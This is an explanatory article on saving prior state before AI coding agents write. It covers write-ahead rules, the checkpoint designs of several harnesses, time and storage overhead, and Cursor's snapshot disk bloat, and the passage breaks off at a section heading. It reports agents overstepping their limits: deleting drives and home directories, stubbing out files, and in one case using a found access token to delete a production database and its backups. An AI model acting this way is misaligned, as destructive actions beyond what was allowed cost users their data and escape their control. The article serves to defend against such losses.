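# Saving prior state before an AI agent writes: costs, races and gaps

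## What does it mean to capture prior state before a write?

Capturing prior state means saving a copy of data before a program changes it, so that someone can put the old data back if the change was a mistake. Databases have done this for decades, mainly to undo half-finished work after a crash. It now matters for AI agents too, because they change files and records with little supervision and sometimes change the wrong ones.

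An agent here is a language model with tools. The model acts on files only by emitting tool calls, which are structured requests such as "write this text to this path" or "run this shell command". A program called the harness executes each call and returns the result to the model, which then issues the next call. Claude Code, Codex and Cursor are harnesses for programming work. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that one session can run through hundreds of these cycles with the user's own privileges.

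### A stock record

Suppose a stock record in a warehouse database has a quantity of 100, and an agent wrongly concludes that it should be 50. Before passing the agent's write on to the database, the harness reads the record and saves the 100. The write then changes the quantity to 50. When somebody notices the mistake, they can undo it by writing 100 back.

The saved 100 is the before-image, a copy of the value that a write replaces. The harness may also save the after-image, which is the 50 or a hash of it (a short fingerprint computed from the data), to check before an undo that the record still holds what the agent wrote. The write set is everything that one action changes, which can include changes that aren't in the command. For example, if a database trigger marks a product "low stock" whenever its quantity falls below 60, that mark is also part of the write set, and writing 100 back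 may not clear it.

A log of the agent's commands can't replace the before-image. The command "Set quantity to 50" is the same whether the record previously held 100 or 7, and after the write, neither the command nor the record contains the old value.

Sometimes an entry did not exist before the write. If the agent created the stock record, undo has to delete it, because leaving a blank record would not restore the prior state. *EvoUndo* (2026), a system for reversing changes that agents make to their own harnesses, therefore saves a flag with each prior value to show whether the entry existed.

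### What agents overwrite and delete

Zhong and colleagues made the first systematic study of how agents misuse their access to files. After excluding duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action, they had 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026, covering 13 harnesses. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blog posts and the National Vulnerability Database. The researchers classified 158 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits with a demonstrated attack path, and 83 as weaknesses without demonstrated impact. They analysed 100 reports by hand to settle the definitions, had an agent label all 290, and then reviewed its output by hand, refining the definitions as they went.

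Their impact figures are based on the 207 incidents and exploits. Writes account for 44% of the harmful operations, deletions for 39% and leaks of secrets for 17%. Some writes replaced source files with placeholder stubs or cut files to zero bytes, and some deletions removed home directories or entire drives. A before-image is relevant to overwriting and deletion but does not help with a leaked password.

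Of the 180 reports with known recoverability in Zhong and colleagues' April 2026 preprint, 40% (about 72) describe harm that the user could not fully reverse. In 23% the loss was total, and in 17% it was partial, such as work not yet committed to Git, the version-control system in which programmers record their code. Another 31% were easy to repair, and 29% took substantial effort, such as a restore from backups. Before-images would not have saved all of the 40%, because the irreversible cases include leaks, but they would probably have spared some of the users in the 29% most of their effort.

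Public reports can establish that these losses happen and how, but they are not a random sample, so none of these percentages is a risk per session. People who restore a file quickly seldom post about it, which inflates the share of permanent losses, and damage that nobody notices goes unreported. Hapuarachchi (2026), in *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, gives the same warning about a related survey of 50 agent harnesses and runtimes. Only 19 of 128 reports of a recovery mechanism in real use describe a full recovery, and for rollback the figure is 1 in 15, but most of the evidence is GitHub issues, which people file when something breaks.

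### Where to make the copy

The harness is the obvious place to capture prior state, since every tool call passes through it. *Parallax* (2026), a design for safer agent systems, takes a snapshot of the affected resource before any action that the system classifies as destructive or irreversible, including file overwrites, deletions and database writes. If the system wrongly classifies an action as harmless, it takes no snapshot.

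A harness can identify what its own file-editing tool is about to change, but it cannot determine from the text of a shell command which files a build script will touch. In a preprint examining six harnesses, Zhong and colleagues found that the rollback features of Claude Code, Cursor and Copilot covered changes made through built-in tools but missed those made through the shell.

A proxy, a program that sits between the agent and a service, can do the same job for remote systems. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes middleware of this kind in which every tool has three parts. "Prepare" saves whatever the undo will need, "exec" performs the change, and "reverse" restores the earlier state. For a tool that deletes a database, "prepare" dumps the schema and all the rows, because nothing can reconstruct them afterwards. A proxy covers every agent that goes through it, but it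 misses changes made by a colleague who logs in to the database directly.

At a lower level, the storage system can make the copy itself. A database can copy the rows that actually change, including those changed by triggers. According to lecture notes from RISELab, a computing laboratory at Berkeley, a log record typically contains the transaction, the page, the position and length of the change, the old data and the new data. A filesystem handles every change to a file, whichever command caused it, which is why Zhong and colleagues built one for agents, called YoloFS. An object store, which keeps whole files under names, can retain the previous version when a new one arrives under the same name.

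The closer to storage the copy is made, the less it depends on predicting a command's effects, but it also loses its connection to a particular action. A snapshot of a whole filesystem doesn't separate the agent's changes from the user's, so rolling back to it can discard both.

### Save first, then write

The before-image must be in safe storage before the write takes effect. *ARIES*, a 1992 paper on database recovery by Mohan, Haderle and colleagues, gives the classic statement of this write-ahead rule. A database may not replace a page on disk until at least the undo part of the matching log record is on stable storage, meaning storage that survives a crash. To enforce this, the database numbers its log records in ascending order and stamps each page with the number of the record for its latest change. Before writing a page to disk, it can check that the log on disk reaches that number.

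SQLite is a small database that runs inside other programs. According to its documentation, in rollback mode SQLite copies the original pages into a separate file, the rollback journal, before it changes the database. Here is the stock record going through that sequence, with a crash after each step.

| Crash after this step | What the disk holds | What recovery does |
|---|---|---|
| Read the 100 | Record 100, no journal | Nothing |
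| Write the 100 to the journal, in memory only | Record 100, journal missing or incomplete | Nothing |
| Flush the journal to disk | Record 100, journal 100 | Writes 100 over 100, which is harmless |
| Begin writing 50 to the record | Record old, new or half-written; journal 100 | Writes 100 back |
| Flush the 50 to disk | Record 50, journal 100 | Writes 100 back |
| Delete the journal | Record 50, no journal | Nothing: the write is final |

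Because the old value, 100, is saved before the new value, 50, is written, the disk never holds a changed record without the means to repair it. If the 50 were written first, a crash before the save would leave a record of 50 and no trace of the 100.

The flush in the third row is easy to overlook. Operating systems hold writes in memory for a while and may reorder them, so a program that saved the 100 and then wrote the 50, in the correct order, can still find only the 50 on disk after a power cut. The flush forces the journal out first. (SQLite's developers note that on some versions of Windows and Linux the flush operation reportedly does not work as advertised, and that there is nothing their software can do about it.)

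This sequence lacks two things that agents need. The first is a before-image that outlives the write. SQLite deletes its journal at the moment the write becomes final, but people usually discover an agent's mistake after that. In 10% of the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell when the user noticed the harm, the user noticed it only later.

The other is certainty about whether the write happened. Suppose the harness sends the write to a remote service and the connection drops before a response arrives. The record now holds either the old value, 100, or the new one, 50, and the harness cannot determine which. If it saved a before-image, it can write 100 in either case, provided nobody else has changed the record. The uncertainty matters much more if the harness logged an operation instead. Mohan and colleagues allow such log entries, for example "add 5 to field 3 of record 15", and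 an entry reading "subtract 50" contains enough information for an undo. But if the subtraction never reached the service, adding 50 back produces 150. ARIES can use the number stamped on each page to determine whether a change was applied, but a harness using somebody else's service often has nothing comparable.

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, apply the write-ahead rule to tool calls. Their scheme grades each call from R0 to R4 by how far its effects can be reversed, with R1 for changes that allow exact restoration. A saved copy can qualify a call for R1 only if the system confirms the copy before sending the call. If the capture fails, the call gets the grade it would have had without a copy, and the default for R2 and above is to ask the user. The classifier checks only that the confirmation is present, so whoever deploys the agent is responsible for making the copy correctly.

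### Four tests for a capture

A copy saved before a write is reliable only if it includes everything the write changes, holds the exact value that the write replaced, and survives the damage it is meant to repair. Capturing it must also add little enough overhead that people leave the feature switched on.

When a capture misses some changes, the gap is hard to spot, because a partial undo looks like a complete one until somebody checks the rest. In one case that Hapuarachchi cites, a user of the harness Kilo Code found that "revert" had undone the main agent's edits but not those of its sub-agents. A capture can also miss files because of where they are. In the study by Zhong and colleagues, 42% of the harm fell outside the project the agent was working on, and a Git repository for that project holds no copy of files elsewhere on the machine.

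A saved value can be inexact even if it was correct when the harness read it. If a shop sells ten units after the harness reads a quantity of 100 and before the agent changes it to 50, the agent's write replaces 90. Undo would then restore 100, which includes ten units that have already been sold. This kind of race is an old problem in databases.

A before-image is most likely to survive where the agent's credentials cannot reach it. In April 2026 an agent working for PocketOS, which supplies software to car-rental businesses, deleted the company's production database. Abdelwahab, writing on the blog of the hosting company Railway, explains that the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to delete the storage volume. The backups were on the same volume as the live data, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)*,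 so one call removed both. Railway recovered the data, but Tom's Hardware quotes the company admitting that such deletions had run immediately, with no way to undo them. Railway's documentation warns that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups. A preprint by Zhong and colleagues mentions a similar failure on a single computer, where an agent deleted files en masse and then crashed, destroying the checkpoints needed for recovery.

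Capturing prior state takes time and space. Even in SQLite, flushing the journal and then the database takes up most of the time of a commit. Lyu and colleagues consider it prohibitive to copy an entire database after every write. Zhong and colleagues found that some users, faced with hundreds of approval prompts per session, had switched to approving everything automatically. Users would probably also turn off a capture that noticeably delayed each call.

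Even a copy that passes all four tests restores only the data. Waghmare and Sufi add two conditions for exact restoration. Whoever is responsible for the action must already be able to write the old state back without another person's help, and no outsider can have seen the changed state or acted on it. If a supplier's system read the false 50 and dispatched another delivery, writing 100 back corrects the record but does not stop the delivery.

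## How much work is it to find and read what a write will change?

A call to a file-editing tool includes the name of the file it will change, but a shell command may change any file without naming it. For example, "make package" contains no file name, and the files it changes depend on a Makefile, the scripts that the Makefile calls, and what is on the disk when those scripts run.

Zhong and colleagues built 11 small tasks around this difficulty. In each, the user asks an agent to run a routine command, such as a linter or a cleanup script, in a project of 10 to 41 lines of code, and the command has a destructive side effect that its text does not reveal. In one task, "make package" deletes the source code, the readme and the licence through a chain of scripts. Claude Code, running Claude Sonnet 4.6 on an ordinary filesystem, let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks, and so did Copilot.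 Claude Code avoided it only in a task with a precompiled program, which it decompiled before asking the user whether to go on. Newer models may well investigate more often, but a harness can't count on that, and reading every script behind every command also takes time.

So harnesses approximate the write set. Some save only the files their own edit tools change, others save the project whenever a command looks dangerous, and others scan the whole directory at every step.

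### Saving what the edit tools touch

Anthropic's Claude Code copies a file just before one of its own tools (Write, Edit or NotebookEdit) changes it. Finding the write set takes no work, because the call contains the path. Claude Code groups the copies into checkpoints, one per user prompt, and the user can later rewind the files to one of them.

Claude Code's rewind misses most of the changes an agent makes through the shell. However, according to Anthropic's developer documentation, it does undo a shell command's change to a file if Write or Edit had already modified that file in the main conversation. Claude Code has a copy of the file by then, and restoring it overwrites any later changes. If a "sed -i" command, which edits files in place, damages two files and only one of them had earlier been changed with an edit tool, a rewind will repair only that one.

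A second gap is edits by subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts for part of a job. Subagents use the same edit tools, but Claude Code usually leaves their edits out of the session's checkpoints, so a rewind doesn't undo them. The exception is a skill (a packaged set of instructions) that runs in a separate context but in the foreground, during the main agent's turn. Anthropic tells users to revert other subagents' edits with Git.

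A rewind also skips symbolic links and hard links, which give one file several names or locations. Hard links are common in projects that use the package manager pnpm, which installs files with them. Claude Code displays a warning with the number of files it skipped. Versions before 2.1.216 did not check for links, so a rewind wrote and deleted through them.

OpenDev, an open-source coding agent for the terminal, began from much the same idea. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, describes a log that records every create, modify or delete operation with the file's path, the time and the file's previous content. Undo reverses the latest recorded operation. The log contains only changes made through the agent's tools. Bui gives the example of "npm install", which installs a JavaScript project's dependencies and can rewrite package-lock.json without any call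 to an edit tool.

### Matching dangerous commands

Hermes Agent, another harness, also covers some shell commands. According to Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback*, it takes a checkpoint before its file tools write and before any terminal command on a list of destructive ones. The list includes "rm", "mv", "cp", "sed -i", "truncate", "dd", output redirects, and the Git commands "reset", "clean" and "checkout". A match shows only that something may change, so Hermes Agent saves the whole project directory instead of trying to work out which files are at risk.

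A list of known commands can miss others that change files. Zhong and colleagues describe the same problem in the filters that harnesses use to decide which commands need approval. "rm", "unlink", "find -delete" and Python's "os.remove" all delete files, and a script with a harmless name can contain any of them. Filters that matched a command's text but missed its effect contributed to 52 of their 290 reports of file misuse. These filters were already long, and Codex's had 120 rules in 4,700 lines of code. A longer list helps with known commands but not with one like "make package", whose text doesn't show which files it will change.

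Hermes Agent also makes at most one checkpoint per directory per turn, which limits the number of scans but makes the order of commands important. Suppose the agent first runs "python cleanup.py", which deletes some reports, and then writes a summary with a file tool. The Python command matches nothing on the list, so it doesn't trigger a checkpoint. The file tool does, but the reports are already gone, so the checkpoint doesn't contain them. An earlier turn's checkpoint, if there is one, may still have them.

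Hermes Agent's checkpoints don't cover some locations, whatever the command. It takes no checkpoints when its terminal runs in a container (an isolated environment with its own files), stores only a commit reference for a Git repository nested inside the project, and skips very large directories. Checkpoints are also off by default because, according to Nous Research, most users never roll back and the stored copies take up a fair amount of space over time.

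### Scanning the directory

A scan doesn't require predicting what a step will write, because the harness records the state of the directory after each step, and that record serves as the before-image for the next one. Once a step has run, comparing the records from before and after it gives the write set.

Bui added such a scan to OpenDev because of the "npm install" problem. At every step that modifies files, OpenDev runs "git add ." and then "git write-tree" against a shadow repository, a hidden Git repository that shares no history with the user's own. The first command scans the project directory for files that differ from the last record, computes a hash of each and stores its content. The second writes a listing of the whole directory and returns a hash that identifies it. To undo a step, OpenDev compares the current directory with the saved listing and checks out the files that differ.

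OpenCode, also a coding harness, scans twice per step. According to OpenCode's *Snapshots*, the harness takes one snapshot immediately before each model call and another when the resulting step ends, and records which paths changed in between. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a recovery system that commits the workspace once for every model call and every tool call. The test tasks took between 51 and 337 such calls on average, depending on the model, so if each scan took one second, it would add between 51 seconds and more than five and a half minutes to a task.

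The time a scan takes depends more on the directory than on the change. As Zhong and colleagues point out, Git has to go through the tracked directory tree to detect changes, then hash the changed files and store separate copies, so the work grows with both the number of files and their size. If checking one file takes 10 microseconds, scanning a project of 50,000 files takes half a second, whether the agent changed a single line or nothing at all.

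Scans also miss some files, though it is easier to say in advance which ones. OpenCode covers only the session's active directory, so a session opened in one package of a large repository has no copy of the other packages. It also requires the project to be in a Git repository. OpenDev copies the ignore rules from the user's repository to leave out build products, but those rules often exclude files of passwords and settings too. Zhuang and colleagues list two smaller gaps in their system: Git cannot represent an empty directory, and the only permission it records is whether a file is executable. Their snapshots also skip the contents of ".git", where a repository keeps its history. The system copies that history separately for repositories in subdirectories, but if the workspace itself is a repository, a rewind restores the files and leaves the agent's commits in place.

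This is how the strategies fare on four actions, if Hermes Agent's checkpoints are switched on and Git doesn't ignore the files in question.

| Action | Claude Code | Hermes Agent | OpenDev |
|---|---|---|---|
| An edit tool changes a project file | Saved | Saved | Saved |
| "rm" deletes a project file that no edit tool has touched | Missed | Saved | Saved |
| "make package" deletes the source directory | Missed, except files edited earlier | Missed, unless an earlier checkpoint holds it | Saved |
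| "sed -i" changes a settings file in the user's home directory | Missed | Missed | Missed |

None of the strategies handles the case in the last row, because all three products check only some locations. A filesystem that intercepts every write could handle it.

When a snapshot fails in Hermes Agent or OpenCode, the agent carries on, and the user may not learn of the gap until they try to undo. Waghmare and Sufi's rule about confirmed copies is stricter, and so is *Cordon* (2026), a design for running an agent's tool calls as transactions. When a tool changes state through a channel that the system can't roll back, Cordon either blocks the operation or records that the agent has gone beyond what can be recovered. Blocking seems too severe for everyday programming, where it might stop half of all commands, but keeping a record takes almost no work and would let users see what an undo won't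 reverse.

### Adding up the time

The time that a capture adds to an agent's work has four parts:

added time = finding + reading + saving − overlap

Finding means working out what the write will change, reading means fetching the old state, and saving means copying that state to storage that survives a crash. Overlap is the part of this work that happens while the agent would have been waiting for the model anyway.

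An agent that makes 200 edits to small files with an edit tool doesn't have to search for what will change, because each call names its file. If reading and saving together take 40 milliseconds per edit and nothing overlaps, the captures add 200 × 0.04 = 8 seconds. A model that needs five seconds to compose each edit would spend 1,000 seconds on the job, so the captures would lengthen it by 0.8%, too little to notice.

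Is 40 milliseconds realistic? *DART* (2026), a system that restores agents to earlier points in a task, offers a rough check. Its bookkeeping took a median of 19 milliseconds in a navigation task that lasted about 9 seconds, and 46 milliseconds in a form-filling task of about 30 seconds. Most of that time went into snapshots, which were no larger than about 15 kilobytes. These figures appear to be for whole runs, not single actions, so 40 milliseconds for each small file leaves a good margin. (The navigation runs with bookkeeping were 1.2 seconds slower overall, sixty times the measured cost. The paper attributes such differences to variation between live runs, which is plausible, but with only five repeats it is hard to be sure.)

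The amount of work changes when the harness saves more than one file. *DeltaBox* (2026) reports measurements of E2B and CubeSandbox, two products that run agents in virtual machines, on programming tasks. *RippleCP* (2026), a study of when checkpoints are worth having, archived a coding agent's workspace and conversation record, leaving out Git history and build directories. The compressed archives averaged only 14 megabytes. Here is what 200 captures of each kind would take without any overlap.

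| What the capture copies | Time per capture | 200 captures |
|---|---|---|
| One small file (assumed) | 0.04 s | 8 s |
| A virtual machine, CubeSandbox | 0.84 s | 2 min 48 s |
| A virtual machine, E2B | 1.07 s | 3 min 34 s |
| An archive of the workspace, *RippleCP* | 4.38 s | 14 min 36 s |

The comparison with virtual machines is not quite fair, because their checkpoints also save running programs. CubeSandbox spent 84% of its checkpoint time on a snapshot of the machine's memory and about 0.13 seconds on everything else. Most of that time is unnecessary if a harness only needs to restore files.

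#### What waiting for the model can hide

Saving prior state can overlap with the wait for the model only if it starts before the next tool call arrives. A harness that copies the file named in the call can't start that early. A snapshot of the whole directory doesn't depend on the call, so the harness can start it as soon as one command finishes, while sending that command's output to the model. The snapshot only has to finish before the next command runs. If the snapshot takes *c* seconds and the model takes *m*, the added time is *c* − *m*, or zero if the model is slower.

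If a model takes three seconds to reply, the virtual-machine checkpoints in the table could finish entirely during that wait. The workspace archive would still add 1.38 seconds per step, or 4 minutes 36 seconds over 200 steps. *DeltaBox* counts a checkpoint as delay on the grounds that an agent cannot proceed until its state is safe. The next command does have to wait, but a model on a remote server can keep generating its reply during the checkpoint, as long as pausing the machine doesn't break the connection.

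*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026), a study of the load that agents put on servers, recommends taking checkpoints during these pauses for another reason. A sandbox's memory use can peak at 28 gigabytes while commands run, and a checkpoint taken in the middle of a compilation would copy temporary data that will soon be discarded. A checkpoint between steps is smaller, and its delay is less noticeable.

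Experiments with *Planarian* (2026), a system for saving and restoring agents' state, show that snapshots slow an agent much less when they fit into the time the model is working. The researchers recorded an agent's tool calls once and replayed them under each system, so that variation in the model's output could not affect the comparison. On nine system-administration tasks, taking a snapshot after every tool call made the work 1% slower with Planarian and 20% slower with full snapshots of the sandbox. On a set of DevOps tasks, which involve deploying and running software, the slowdowns were under 3% and 59%. Full snapshots and rollbacks on the DevOps tasks took about 24 times as long as Planarian's, which made them hard to fit into the time the model was working. Most of the system-administration tasks wrote little to the filesystem, so the 1% is probably a favourable case.

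### When requests are the limit

Overlap doesn't help when the constraint is the number of requests a service accepts. Suppose an agent must correct 50,000 records in a remote service that accepts 100 requests per minute from the customer's account, counting both reads and writes. The writes alone take 50,000 / 100 = 500 minutes, a little over eight hours. If the harness reads each record before changing it, the job needs 100,000 requests and takes 1,000 minutes, or 16 hours and 40 minutes. It makes no difference whether a read takes 10 milliseconds or 500, because the job spends nearly all of its time waiting for the rate limit to allow the next request. Because the limit applies to the whole account, the customer's other requests to the service also compete with the agent's for twice as long.

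The obvious remedy is to read in batches. If one request can return *b* records, the whole job takes

(50,000 / 100) × (1 + 1/*b*) minutes.

Reading 10 records per request brings the total to 550 minutes, and reading 100 brings it to 505. At 100 per request, the before-images add five minutes, compared with more than eight hours for single reads. Batching also lengthens the gap between reading and writing. If the harness reads everything at the start, the last before-image is about 500 minutes old when its write goes out, and a colleague could have changed the record in that time. Reading 100 records and writing them before reading the next 100 keeps the gap to about a minute with the same number of requests.

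The extra read can also be unnecessary. An agent has usually read the records before deciding which are wrong, and the responses passed through the harness. The harness may be able to keep those responses as before-images if they contain the whole record and are recent enough. Some services return the old value in their reply to the write, which removes both the separate read and the gap between the read and the write.

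### Blind writes

Databases differ in how much extra work a before-image takes, and much of the difference depends on whether the write would have read the old value anyway. The storage system can carry out a blind write without reading the old value. "Set the quantity to 50" can be blind, but "Reduce the quantity by 50" requires the old value, at least if the database has to store the result.

Log-structured storage is designed to make blind writes take little work. When the new quantity arrives, the database appends it to a log on disk and puts it in a table in memory, which completes the write without looking up the old value, 100. Later it flushes the table to disk as a new file, which it never modifies. The 100 stays in an older file until the database removes it much later, when it merges files in the background.

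The database reads more slowly than it writes, because it may have to check the table in memory and then several files on disk to find the latest value. Requesting a before-image therefore adds a slow read before a write that would otherwise be fast because it needs no read.

ScyllaDB, a distributed database, stores data in this way. In its documentation, ScyllaDB's *Preimages and postimages*, the company warns that to produce before-images the database must perform a read before each write, and that this "increases latencies significantly". It gives no figure, and any figure would depend on how often the old data is already in memory. The steps make the reason clear enough, though. ScyllaDB keeps copies of each row on several machines. With three copies and the recommended setting, called QUORUM, a write is complete when two of the machines have confirmed it. With before-images on, the database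 must first collect answers to a read from two machines and only then start the write, so it waits for the network twice in succession. (The read and the write are also not a single atomic step, so another client's write can slip in between them.)

Operators can limit the extra work by enabling before-images table by table. ScyllaDB says on its blog that it doesn't want users to enable them for everything, because of the work the extra read takes. Operators can also request only the columns that a write changes, so that an update to the quantity saves the old value, 100, but not the product's description. Adding an after-image to a before-image requires no further read, because the database computes it from the old row and the change.

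Saving a before-image can take far more work than the write itself when a column holds a large collection. Adding one element to a set of 10,000 is a tiny blind write, but to save the before-image, ScyllaDB has to read the entire set, fit it into one continuous block of memory and store it again. The company therefore describes the feature as unsuited to large collections.

#### Deletions without a before-image

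ScyllaDB doesn't generate before-images for range and partition deletes because the work would be unbounded. A partition is a group of rows with the same partition key. If every stock record has its warehouse as the partition key, one short statement can delete all the records for a warehouse, or those for a range of products within it. ScyllaDB does this by writing a small marker that hides the old rows, without needing to know how many there are. To generate before-images, it would have to find and read every one of those rows.

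This arrangement is close to the worst possible for undo. The log keeps the old value of 100 when an agent deletes one stock record, but records only that a deletion took place when the agent deletes the whole warehouse. A harness could refuse such bulk deletions, or it could list the rows first and delete them one at a time. The second option restores the before-images, but it replaces one log marker with perhaps 50,000 reads and 50,000 deletions.

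### Updates that read the old row anyway

Many databases keep each row in one place and update it there. To change the quantity, SQLite has to find the page that contains the record and load it into memory, which also loads the old value of 100. Reading the old value therefore adds almost no work, and only saving it remains. The same applies to a relative change such as "reduce by 50", and to an edit tool that replaces one passage in a file, since it must read the file to find the passage. A tool that overwrites a whole file makes a blind write, meaning it doesn't need to read the old contents first.

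Saving the old version can still be slow if the database does it badly. MongoDB stores records as documents and has to find a document before updating it, so the old version is available. MongoDB 6.0 can save these old versions for its change streams, which are feeds of changes that other programs follow. *Change stream pre-image write performance degrades under certain conditions* describes a fault that MongoDB's developers found in a pre-release version in 2022. With the saving of old versions switched on, the throughput of updates and deletions could fall by a factor of more than ten.

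The fault arose when more than one collection with before-images had been active. It appeared only on the second and later runs of a test, and not always, because it depended partly on the random identifiers that MongoDB assigns to collections. Someone measuring the overhead on a single fresh collection would probably have missed it. The fault affected release candidate 5 of version 6.0, and MongoDB fixed it in release candidate 11 and in the first candidate for 6.1, before the final release of either version. It therefore doesn't show how much overhead before-images add in MongoDB today, but it is a good reason to measure overhead with several tables in use and over repeated runs.

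Even a database that works properly has to capture a before-image for every write, which adds up when writes are frequent. *Capture pre-images for ONLY specified change events*, a request to MongoDB, describes a customer that takes in 16 to 20 million documents every 20 minutes and updates each about 30 times. At 20 million documents, that is 600 million updates, or 500,000 before-images per second. The customer needs before-images only for deletions, one per document, and wanted to avoid capturing the rest. An agent's harness could also skip some before-images if it has a way to identify the updates it can recompute, though with agents, unwanted overwrites are as common as unwanted deletions.

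Stored before-images can also use processor time and disk access after the write. MongoDB's 2026 ticket *Investigate changes in SERVER-123147* describes background sampling of the collection that holds them, which can compete with users' queries for these resources. MongoDB expects little effect in general because the sampling is rare. On clusters where storage is separate from the database servers, however, sampling happens each time a server takes over as the primary, and the developers think a slight slowdown just afterwards is conceivable. They are adding counters for the number of sampling passes and the time they take, which would let an operator check whether a slow period coincides with a pass.

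## How much space do saved copies take, and what do tools leave out?

Before-images stay on disk after the write, and the space they need depends mostly on whether a tool copies whole files or only the parts that changed. If an agent changes a file of size *S* on *n* occasions and the tool copies the whole file each time, the copies take up

*n* × *S*

If the tool makes one full copy and then saves only the changed data, an amount *d* per change, they take up

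*S* + *n* × *d* + metadata

The metadata is the record of where each saved piece belongs.

Suppose stock records are kept in a 2 GB database file, and an agent corrects 200 of them one at a time, capturing the prior state before each correction. The database writes in 4 KB pages, so each correction changes 4 KB of the file, even though the quantity is only a few bytes long. Saving a full copy each time takes 200 × 2 GB = 400 GB. Saving only the changed blocks takes 200 × 4 KB = 800 KB, plus 2 GB for the first full copy.

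Metadata can take more space than the data if a tool stores a complete block list with every capture. The file has about 500,000 blocks, so a list with a 32-byte hash for each takes 16 MB, which adds up to 3.2 GB over the 200 captures. A tool that records only the position of the changed block needs a few bytes per capture.

Block size also matters, since the same 200 corrections would take 200 MB with 1 MB blocks. Fixed-size blocks also work badly for text, because a line inserted near the top of a file shifts everything below it, so none of the later blocks match the old ones. A delta handles insertions better. It is a set of instructions for building one version of a file from another, such as "copy the first 5,000 bytes, insert this line, then copy the rest".

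Blocks and deltas are useless without the version they refer to. If the agent deletes the whole database, the 0.8 MB of old blocks can't restore it unless the first copy also survives. Any one of the 200 full copies could on its own restore the file.

### How a shadow repository stores a file

Several harnesses leave storage to Git, which writes whole copies at first and may turn them into deltas later. A file goes through these steps in a shadow repository:

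1. Git reads the file and computes a hash of its content.
2. If the repository already has an object with that hash, Git stores nothing new.
3. Otherwise, Git compresses the whole file and writes it as a new object, with the hash as its name.
4. Git writes a listing that connects file names to hashes. The harness can wrap the listing in a commit and point a reference, which is a named pointer, at it.
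5. Later, Git may pack many objects into one file and replace some of them with deltas.
6. Garbage collection deletes old objects that no reference leads to.

Frequent snapshots of source code take little space because Git doesn't store the same content twice. If a project has 5,000 files and the agent changes one of them 200 times, Git stores each of the other 4,999 only once. Git identifies stored content by a hash that doesn't depend on the file's name, so a copy of a file under another name adds only an entry in a directory listing.

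Git at first stores a changed file again in full, as an example in its online manual shows. Adding a ten-byte line to a source file of 22,044 bytes creates a new object, and each version takes up about 7 KB after compression. After the repository is packed, the newer version takes 5,799 bytes and the older one only 20, because Git now stores the older version as a delta. It keeps the newer version whole on the assumption that people will want it more often. To undo the change, Git has to rebuild the older version, which is quick for a file of this size.

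Git may pack a repository too late to help, or may never pack it. By default, it packs automatically once a repository has about 6,700 unpacked objects or more than 50 packs. Suppose an agent changes a 100 MB database 200 times in a small project. Each capture adds three objects (the file, a listing and a commit), or about 600 in total. That is far below the limit, so all 200 versions stay on disk whole, taking up to 20 GB before compression. Git also checks the limit only when somebody runs certain everyday commands, so a harness that builds its snapshots from lower-level commands may have to start the packing itself.

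Git's garbage collection keeps everything in a shadow repository that a reference leads to, however old it is, so a harness that gives every checkpoint a reference has to remove old references before Git can free their space. A harness that makes snapshots with "git write-tree" alone and stores only the listing's hash could lose its before-images, because that command creates no reference, and by default garbage collection can delete unreferenced objects once they are two weeks old.

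### Files that deltas don't help

Git would store each of the 200 captures of the 2 GB database as a full copy. According to its documentation, Git compresses files above 512 MiB whole and doesn't attempt deltas for them, to avoid using too much memory. If the database compressed to a third of its size, as the source file in the manual did, the copies would still take up about 133 GB.

Users can change this threshold, and Scherer (2021) describes a server where it was too low. The server held copies of the Linux kernel's source code, and its threshold was apparently around 100 KB, so Git stored every version of the larger source files without deltas. When Scherer repacked one repository with the threshold back at 512 MB, the repository shrank from 9.1 GB to 1.9 GB. Deltas evidently save a lot of space on text, and raising the threshold above 2 GB might do the same for the database, if the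 machine has enough memory.

Delta compression would not do much for files that are already compressed. *Large files with Git* (anarc.at, 2018) points out that a JPEG image tends to change completely after even a tiny edit, which leaves a delta almost nothing to reuse. Word documents and Excel spreadsheets are zip archives, so they have a similar problem. GitHub's *When to use Git LFS* warns that Git duplicates binaries and files that compress poorly when they change. If an agent edits a 10 MB presentation 200 times, its shadow repository may grow by close to 2 GB, and packing won't recover much of that.

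Git's *large-object-promisors*, a design document for storing large files elsewhere, cites statistics from the hosting service GitLab in which files over 1 MB, often binary, use more than 75% of the disk space. Git also spends processor time and memory trying to shrink these files when it packs them. A harness can therefore save most of its space by skipping large files, and several do.

### A store without a limit

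In March 2026, a Cursor user whose free disk space was shrinking found 72 pack files of over 1 GB each and 306 more between 500 MB and 1 GB, which took up at least 225 GB in total. Cursor's staff replied in the forum thread, *pack eating up disk space*, that the snapshot system had no disk usage limit. They suggested deleting the snapshots folder, which would remove the saved checkpoints but not the user's code.

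Deleting the folder freed space only temporarily. One user emptied it, restarted Cursor and watched it grow from 2.4 GB to 44 GB. Another found 213 packs for a single project, totaling 122 GB, after about three days. De Leeuw van Weenen (2026) saw packs of about 1 GB appear with no project open, and still had the problem after updating to version 2.6.19.

The growth formula can't explain this behaviour. If nothing changes, *d* is zero, and a tool that saves only changed data should add almost nothing. The 213 packs were all between about 600 and 740 MB, which suggests that Cursor was packing the same files repeatedly. One user fixed the problem by going back to version 2.5. These figures therefore show how much space a fault can use when the store has no size limit, but they don't measure how much space undo normally needs.

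Cursor's staff later wrote in the same thread that they had added a limit for snapshot packs, and told users to update. That probably fixed the March problem, but the snapshots folder can still grow for another reason. In August 2026, a user of version 3.16.29 reported in *Codebase snapshot staging packs leak to disk on canceled push* that the folder held 10.93 GiB of leftover packs. With seven windows open, Cursor had packed the same folder of Codex data three times, at 3.22 GiB each, and a folder of Claude data four times, at about 325 MiB each.

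The user read Cursor's code and concluded that these packs were meant for upload to Cursor's servers, not for undo. Cursor normally deletes each pack after the upload attempt, but it skips the deletion if the process responsible is shutting down, and it doesn't check for leftover packs when it next starts. Anyone who builds a checkpoint store could make the same mistake, because a limit on finished snapshots doesn't remove half-finished ones.

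### How Hermes Agent limited its store

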